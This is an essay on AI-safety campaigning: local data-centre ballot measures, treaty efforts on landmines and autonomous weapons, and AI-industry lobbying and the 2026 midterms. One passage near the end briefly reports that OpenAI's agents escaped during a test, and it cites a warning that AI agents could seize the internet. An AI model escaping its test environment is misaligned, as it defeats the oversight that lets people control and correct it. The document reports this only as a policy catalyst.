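Opponents of data centres have won far more often than the privacy groups. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gave an early figure of at least 33, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44. In all three, the only exception is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

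Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, including Granville and Piqua, and four that banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Twenty-five megawatts can power a fairly large ordinary data centre but is far too little for a site that trains frontier models. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

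Some of these wins are smaller than the headlines suggested. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The National Law Review found that many measures cover only projects above a certain size or last only for a limited time, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects already approved. A few of the Illinois ballot questions were only advisory.

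Voters made these decisions, and local officials will apply them. State executives also have powers over data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott reportedly paused grid approvals in August 2026, with exemptions. A project that cannot connect to the grid has to generate its own electricity or wait, so such a pause can delay construction without changing planning law. FOX 2 Detroit reports that Abbott lost his seat in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. If she takes office and keeps to that position, Texas could get a stricter limit than Abbott's.

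The main advantage for opponents of data centres is that a developer needs permission to build, so delay helps them, as it helped opponents of fracking in New York. The harm is also local and easy to understand. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida, quoted in the Mother Jones article, said that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. These concerns cross party lines. In one October poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

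Campaigning in a small town is also cheap. Volunteers can collect the signatures for a ballot measure and speak to a good share of the voters in person. Citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the November measures. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to inflate this figure, but even a much smaller ratio would suggest that money made little difference. The record of 40 out of 41 makes these campaigns look easier than they are, because people are most likely to put a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong.

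### Why building limits do not make models safer

None of these measures requires a developer to test a model, report an incident or protect the model's weights. A town that made a building permit depend on a model's safety test results would probably have trouble defending the condition in court, since planning powers cover the use of land. Even if the town won, the developer could build in another town.

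Local limits on data centres could still slow AI development if enough places adopted them, because frontier training needs a great deal of computing power. Some campaigners who want a pause may welcome that, but the limits would be a crude way to get one because they also apply to data centres that store hospital records or stream films. Existing data centres would keep running, and The National Law Review predicts they will become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. That would help the companies that already have the most computing power, which are also the most likely to train the most capable models.

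Developers could also address the voters' complaints without reducing the risks of AI itself. The National Law Review suggests that developers who pay for their own infrastructure or generate power on site may be better placed to meet local objections. A company that did both, and found a quiet site with plenty of water, might satisfy the residents completely and still train a model there that nobody knew how to control.

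## Lobbying foreign ministries for a treaty

Some campaigners want governments to agree on common rules by treaty, so that a developer cannot avoid them by training its models elsewhere. Diplomats negotiate treaties on instructions from their governments, and they seldom need a legislature's permission to start.

Many disarmament talks run by consensus, which in practice gives every participant a veto. When a few states veto a treaty, campaigners can persuade governments that already agree with them to negotiate elsewhere, under rules that allow a vote. The reluctant states can then no longer block the treaty, though nobody can make them join it. The campaigners need at least one government to host the talks, because a non-profit cannot convene a treaty conference by itself.

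### The landmine treaty

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. The obvious forum for negotiating a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons thought to be excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its members finished reviewing it in May 1996. They tightened the rules but did not agree on a ban, so armies could go on laying anti-personnel mines that met certain technical standards.

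Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996, and about 50 took part. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of the diplomats by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which governments had not yet negotiated. Austria wrote the draft, Belgium hosted a preparatory conference, and the final talks took place in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

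In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. The campaigners had an unusually good case, since mines were maiming farmers and children in dozens of countries, and many armies could do without them.

### Stop Killer Robots and the Geneva talks

The longest-running AI campaign of this kind concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 member organisations, launched its campaign in 2013. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing these weapons in Geneva the next year, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017.

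*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that an army cannot use within the laws of war and limit the rest. Governments disagree about which weapons belong in each tier, and even about what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and attack a target, because a broader definition might include guided missiles.

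The consensus rule has also let one country keep campaigners out of the room. At a session in 2022, Russia blocked basic procedural decisions for two days, until the chair moved the talks to an informal format. This change ended the public video stream, according to Stop Killer Robots. Members also held their November 2024 meeting informally, after Russia demanded limits on observers (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

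Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. Austria has sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on it before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining |
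| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |

The six states that voted against the resolution in the full Assembly in 2025 were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. A year earlier the United States had voted for it and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of administration in Washington.

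These resolutions are not binding, and they asked for fairly little. The 2024 text set up two days of consultations in New York, and the 2025 text encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution that the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets as a call for governments to negotiate an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

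In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for new international rules by 2026. Reports differ on what Guterres expected by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, whereas A News reports that he wanted governments to have concluded a treaty. The second account fits the 2023 appeal better, though governments missed the deadline under either one.

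### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's members were due to hold their five-yearly review conference that November. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week at one of the group's sessions that year.

In September the experts agreed on a text for the conference to work from, after the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending it. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike (RBC-Ukraine, *Росія не зняла заперечень*). Campaigners wanted the conference to give diplomats one year to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama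 proposed negotiations. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members.

Russia did most of the blocking. On the Monday it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which again pushed the talks into an informal format. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank. He works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but the stages he lists are specific:

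- The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday night it had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

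The members finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding.

The United States also opposed a binding treaty and had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Israel opposed binding rules as well. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation had at least looked for a compromise, while the Russians had stalled in bad faith.

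The positions of some European governments are harder to establish. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules. The German foreign ministry's statement may explain the difference. According to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the ministry was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting something weaker. Campaigners who count such a government as a supporter may lose its support in the final hours of negotiations.

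Russia's delegates reportedly insisted they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A campaigner may therefore fail even after convincing every diplomat in Geneva, because a minister or president at home makes the decision and also listens to the defence ministry.

### Whether to leave the forum

Campaigners have talked for years about following the landmine example. Fortune (2021) reported that they named the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models after the previous review conference failed in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged governments to find another forum. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argues that a forum's failure can help a campaign because it rallies willing states and stigmatises the ones that used their veto. It notes that the landmine talks left the CCW after a single failed conference.

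The governments stayed in Geneva anyway. Bruun and colleagues found that most of them still considered the CCW the best forum at the end of 2025, partly because they were waiting for the result of the experts' mandate. The main argument for staying is that the countries that build these weapons take part in the CCW. That argument weakened in November, when the majority made repeated concessions and Russia still refused to negotiate.

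The new mandate may further delay a break. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", and a cautious foreign minister can now say that the talks deserve two more years. A collapse might have suited the campaigners better. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is about how long the landmine ban took. Austria and Belgium, which did much of the work on that ban, are among the seven countries that proposed negotiations this time. One of the seven would be a natural host for those negotiations.

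Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about frontier models, because it would mainly restrict what armies may buy and use. A company could still train a dangerous general-purpose model without violating the treaty.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some employees of leading AI companies. They urged governments to agree on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used to do, and to have the agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

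The organisers gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left governments to choose the lines. This made the call easier to sign, as with ControlAI's campaign statement in Britain, but it also left any foreign ministry that agreed with the call without a draft to work on. The landmine campaigners had asked for a ban on one kind of weapon, which any diplomat could understand.

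The call also had no forum with the power to act on it. The UN set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, but the panel's reports do not prescribe policy and the Dialogue is for discussion. Two days after the call appeared, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

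By early December 2026, with under four weeks left before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The closest proposal was Burnham's Manchester Compact, which he hopes leaders will sign eleven months after the deadline. The organisers probably chose a date that no treaty on such a broad subject could have met. The landmine ban took fourteen months from Axworthy's invitation to signature, even with a host, a draft and an agreed subject.

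### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A binding treaty on AI already exists on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others signed later.

Civil society groups took part as observers but lost their place in the drafting, the most important stage. In January 2023, at American request, the governments moved the drafting into a group open only to countries that might join the treaty. The United States reportedly did not want to show outsiders its negotiating position. Campaigners could still comment when the full committee met, but by then the governments had often settled the wording. Unlike the drafters of the EU's code of practice, the governments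 also excluded companies.

The governments argued most about whether the convention should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to, while the United States wanted to limit it to public authorities. Dozens of campaign groups protested against exempting companies. Under the compromise, each country must apply the convention to its public authorities. For companies, it may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

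The convention also leaves out national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A government could therefore comply fully without putting any new duty on a company training a frontier model. No court enforces the convention, and there is no fine for breaking it. It is mostly useful to the human rights groups, who can cite it when a public body uses AI unfairly.

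The convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Nobody ratified it in the first year. British campaigners were still asking Burnham to ratify it in November 2026, more than two years after Britain signed. The other governments had weakened the text for the Americans, who have since become much more hostile to international rules on AI.

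### What happens after a government signs

Signing a treaty normally shows only that a government intends to join. The country is bound once it ratifies, which usually requires approval from the legislature the campaigners were trying to avoid. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all of them vote. President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but then has to rely on existing powers to carry them out.

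Most countries also need a domestic law before they can enforce a treaty against companies. Britain signed the landmine ban in December 1997. The following July, Parliament passed the Landmines Act, which set a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison, and ministers then ratified the treaty.

A campaign that wins a treaty still needs a statute, but it is much better placed to get one, because the government has promised other countries that it will act. Legislators also have a finished text that does not put their own companies at a disadvantage against those in other member countries. Britain passed the Landmines Act less than eight months after signing the landmine treaty, while Labour's promise of binding AI regulation has gone more than two years without a bill. In the United States a treaty is less helpful, because it needs more votes in the Senate than an ordinary statute does.

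### Is a treaty worth having without the leading states?

The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, seem unlikely any time soon to join a treaty that restrains those companies. In February 2026 both refused to sign even a joint declaration on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The article also quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who warned that negotiations risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

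Supporters answer that a treaty can change the behaviour of countries that never join. WGCU notes that the United States stayed out of the landmine ban but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. The stigma a treaty creates can also affect companies. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty against them. Some states also join late. France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than twenty years before joining in 1992.

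The landmine treaty's record has worsened in recent years. In November 2024 the United States approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. The stigma against mines had lasted almost thirty years, but it did not keep these governments in the treaty once they felt threatened by Russia. None of the major powers that stayed out in 1997 has joined since.

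Stigma would probably work less well on AI training. Photographs of people who had lost limbs made landmines hard to defend, but a training run happens inside a data centre, and outsiders may not know about it. Many voters also like the products it leads to. A country can give up landmines without caring much who else has them, but a government that fears losing control of superintelligence gains very little from a ban if the two countries most likely to build it keep working on it.

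A treaty among the others could still have some practical force. It would cover Google DeepMind and Mistral, and members could set common terms for foreign companies that sell models to their citizens. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so a coalition that included the Netherlands could in theory restrict a supply that every leading developer depends on. The United States would retaliate, and the Dutch government has so far mostly aligned its export controls with American policy.

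The case for a treaty without the United States is stronger when the rules are limited. European countries that agreed on incident reporting or outside audits would learn more about the models sold to their citizens, even if the United States did not join. They would also have a tested text ready if an accident changed minds in Washington. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence eventually have to win over the American and Chinese governments.

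## How the AI industry lobbies governments, and when it loses

AI companies lobby the same ministers, regulators and diplomats as the campaigners, usually with far more money and staff. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such imbalances are normal. A small group will organise if each member has enough at stake to make lobbying worthwhile even alone. Such a group is called a concentrated interest. A larger group may have more at stake in total, but if each member has only a little, hardly anyone will find lobbying worth the trouble.

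Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government proposes a testing rule that would cost each of five AI firms $40 million a year. The rule would also lower each citizen's yearly risk of dying in an AI accident by one in two million. In a country of 100 million people, that would save about 50 lives a year. If officials value a life at $10 million, the country would be much better off with the rule, because the yearly benefit would be $500 million, or $5 a person, against a total cost of $200 million.

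Now suppose a $5 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 25 percentage points. One firm could expect to save $10 million in the first year, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. A citizen who stands to gain $5 from the rule would lose money by taking an afternoon off to write to a minister. Her letter would hardly change the outcome, and she would get the protection anyway if other people won it. If every citizen gave ten cents, they could outspend the firm two to one, but none of them has a financial reason to give.

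Campaign groups exist despite this because some people give on principle and a few rich donors can pay for what millions of others will not. The firms may also want different things, and both factors mattered in 2026.

### Access to British ministers

The Guardian counted 639 meetings between British ministers and technology companies in the two years to October 2025, and 75 with child-safety groups. Critics say this imbalance gives companies too much influence over upcoming safety laws, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The meetings covered all subjects, so the total does not measure how often they discussed AI rules.

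Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports that ministers and senior officials had 161 recorded meetings with the technology industry in Labour's first six months in office (July to December 2024), about six a week. In 90 of them, ministers met executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met seven large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, 15 times between January and March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter (Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025)).

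Nineteen days after the 2024 election, Kyle met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for 25 minutes. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's AI work, including legislation and safety. At the time, ministers were planning a bill on frontier models that would have applied to Google DeepMind. They later delayed the bill and then dropped it, but the published record doesn't show that Hassabis asked them to.

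Official counts also miss some access. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reports that Varun Chandra, a business adviser to the prime minister, met executives from six companies between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed regulatory changes and AI, and in one meeting he offered to help an executive see the prime minister.

### Lobbying budgets in Brussels and Washington

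Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta alone declared €10 million. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024), which uses older figures, lists Google as the largest corporate spender in any industry, with €5.75 million. Companies declare these amounts themselves, and the totals cover competition, privacy and advertising as well as AI.

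American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The reports list the subjects a company raised, but not how much it spent on each or which side it took. Anthropic's increase may therefore include lobbying for regulation, and some of Meta's spending had nothing to do with AI.

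These sums are small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but large for a campaign group such as ControlAI, which had roughly three people working on the whole British Parliament.

### The 2026 midterms

The industry's political money in the United States went mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks concentrated on AI. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results.

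| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

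Leading the Future has the better win rate, but the comparison is misleading because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) explains the same tactic in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC claimed a 92 per cent success rate. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

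The AI industry's political committees mostly avoided close races in November. Using federal election records up to late October, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in riskier races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, also lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, even though a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

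Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, so other legislators could easily see his defeat as a warning. But Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. The defeat also cost Leading the Future money, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

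Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the elections, according to a report Zvi quoted. Some candidates accepted help without adopting the donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

The donors may still get what they want. Blocking a bill takes far fewer allies in Congress than passing one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Donors can also gain influence without mentioning AI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops frontier models, spent more than $445 million on the elections, several times as much as the two AI networks combined.

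### Expertise, jobs and investment

Officials often need information that only the companies have. A regulator writing a testing rule has to know how long a test takes, what it costs and whether a developer could cheat on it. Few civil servants have trained a frontier model, and the people who have can earn far more in industry. Britain's AISI has reduced this dependence by hiring its own researchers, but it still relies on companies for access to unreleased models.

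People also move between government and the companies. Rishi Sunak, who set up the body that became AISI when he was prime minister, took advisory jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, points out that Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. In January 2025 Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, became interim chair of Britain's competition regulator. A former minister knows whom to call in government and what worries them. A serving official who hopes for a job in the industry may also go easier on it, although nobody can observe that motive directly.

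Investment gives companies a further advantage with governments that want economic growth. The British technology department defended its many meetings partly by citing £44 billion of AI investment over the previous year. While Chandra was meeting the American companies, ministers were preparing energy subsidies and easier planning approval for data centres. A minister who has announced a multibillion-pound data centre has a reason to avoid a quarrel with its owner, even if the owner never threatens to leave.

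Companies can also shape how officials and reporters think about regulation. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 methods of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to serve itself rather than the public. They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these methods. Attempts to shape public debate were among the most common, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The study does not measure how much capture takes place or whether the methods worked. Reporters also choose which events to cover, so the count is a poor guide to how often companies use each method.

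### What research finds about influence

Researchers who study influence usually compare what lobbyists asked for with what a government decided. The best-known study of American agencies, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), examined more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 public comments. Business comments influenced the final rules, but comments from others did not. Business also had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

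Companies can lobby again after an agency has finished its draft. The president's budget office reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules changed more when groups had lobbied the office, and change was more likely when only business groups had done so. They did not find the same effect for public-interest groups, but those groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, too few to show much, as they explain in *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). Trump extended this review to independent agencies in 2025, so a campaigner who wins at one of those agencies may have to win again at the budget office.

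In a study of 90 environmental rules on toxic substances, regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Agencies had to answer those comments to satisfy the courts, so a company can take up a lot of an agency's time even when its arguments fail.

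Business does not always win. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compared the outcomes of 70 European legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 with the positions of more than 1,000 organisations, and found that citizen groups were on average more successful than business. Many of the proposals tightened regulation, so companies were defending existing rules against a Commission and a Parliament that wanted to change them. Companies did better when a proposal caused little conflict. These findings may not apply to the technical rules that officials write after a law is passed, when fewer people are paying attention.

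More recent American work also suggests that agencies don't simply do what companies tell them. Alexander Love (2026), as summarised by Tran and colleagues, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text. They often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court while keeping control of what it says.

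In AI rulemaking, trade associations supplied some of the evidence that individual businesses left out of their comments. Tran and colleagues found that the associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of the businesses. But many of the proposals and requests for information in their study have not led to a regulation, so the study cannot show who influenced the outcomes.

American and European studies therefore disagree about how often business wins, partly because they examine different decisions. They agree more closely that business did well when it was the only side lobbying or when an issue caused little conflict. This is encouraging for campaigners, since a small group can at least make sure that companies are not the only side lobbying.

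### Why access does not prove influence

A technology minister will meet technology companies whether or not they change his mind. Companies also tend to lobby hardest when they expect to lose, so a burst of meetings can be a sign of weakness. And ministers who want growth may favour light regulation before anyone lobbies them. Spotlight on Corruption's *Business groups providing hospitality get most government meetings, new analysis reveals* (2025) found that the business groups that gave British departments the most hospitality also got the most meetings. Hospitality may help companies get meetings, but large companies also have more reasons to meet officials and more money to spend on hospitality.

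Kyle's offer to help Amazon with Britain's competition regulator may not have affected the regulator's decision, although the timing looks damning. In September 2024, while the regulator was examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Kyle told an Amazon executive that he "would advocate" for the company. Later that month the regulator announced that it would not pursue the case. Its stated reason was that the deal fell outside its merger powers, partly because Anthropic's British turnover was too small. Kyle's offer was still a poor way for a minister to treat an independent regulator.

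Companies can also influence an official without meeting her. She may drop a proposal because she expects them to fight it, which leaves nothing in the records. But Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies regulatory capture, warns against inferring capture merely because a rule matches what an industry wanted. It is better evidence if an official changed course soon after a company asked. Trump postponed his May 2026 order on AI testing on the day he was due to sign it, so the phone calls that came before the postponement are stronger evidence than any count of meetings.

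### Public attention and visible harm

Companies have the greatest advantage on subjects that few people follow. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of how several countries regulated corporate takeovers and executive pay. Managers usually got their way on takeover rules, which voters ignored and politicians found technical, but they had more trouble with executive pay because it made people angry. Culpepper attributes the difference to salience, meaning how much attention the public and the press pay to an issue when it is decided. An unpopular policy can survive for years when its salience is low.

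By November 2026, AI had become unpopular and prominent in the United States. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent considered AI and data centres an important factor in their vote, which suggests that they were paying attention to the issue. But the question prompted voters by naming the issue, and HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that in other polls voters do not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

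Data centres also account for some of the anger. A voter who objects to her electricity bill may not care how a developer tests its models, so companies could lose a public dispute over data centres and still get their way on testing rules that attract less attention. Campaigners who win a general promise from a minister therefore have good reason to stay involved while the rules are drafted. Google and Microsoft got much of what they wanted on discrimination while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice, long after the public argument over the AI Act.

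Attention from legislators can help a campaign even when they pass no law. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 American rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. The groups had less influence on an agency when Congress was paying attention to it, but attention from the president had no such effect. A campaign that lobbies an agency might therefore ask friendly legislators to write to the agency or hold a hearing. This could also weaken the campaign's own influence, but campaigners usually have less influence than the industry to begin with.

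A visible accident can quickly draw public attention to an issue. In the early 1960s, drug companies helped weaken an American bill on medicines. In July 1962 the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, had nearly reached the American market. The victims were children, and newspapers could print their photographs. Congress passed a much stronger law within three months.

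The break-in at Hugging Face had no such victims, but it still led politicians to consider a wider range of demands. Zvi, who wants strict regulation, says that a power to halt a company's internal use of a model would earlier have been "a complete non-starter". After OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, Anthropic included that power in its own draft bill. Zvi also reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked that it stop testing more advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

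### Anthropic and the divided industry

A minister can more easily reject a rule if every company it would cover says compliance is impossible. When one large developer says it could comply, the others have to explain why they cannot. California offers a rough comparison. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, saying that powerful AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). Newsom signed SB 53, but it was also a milder bill, so Anthropic's support was only part of the difference.

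Anthropic went further in September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Amodei was worried that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within a year, according to CNA's "Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers". Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...".

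On 16 October, five weeks after the essay, Politico reported that Anthropic had been giving congressional offices its draft bill, which would let a judge halt a model only if it threatened mass casualties or enormous damage. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the results and have independent evaluators examine them. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

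Critics objected that the draft was much weaker than the essay. Mother Jones pointed out that the draft ignored harms such as fraud and would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*), which could include parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

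Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than anything other frontier companies had done. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. This is a serious criticism, because it means a company asking for regulation was offering Congress less than some members had already proposed.

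Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied at length, and Zvi quotes the reply and answers it point by point. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted because some ideas, including those on pacing, were too new to put into legal language. He said the company had taken the damage threshold from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He also said that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left states free to regulate as they liked, but that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states kept an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators.

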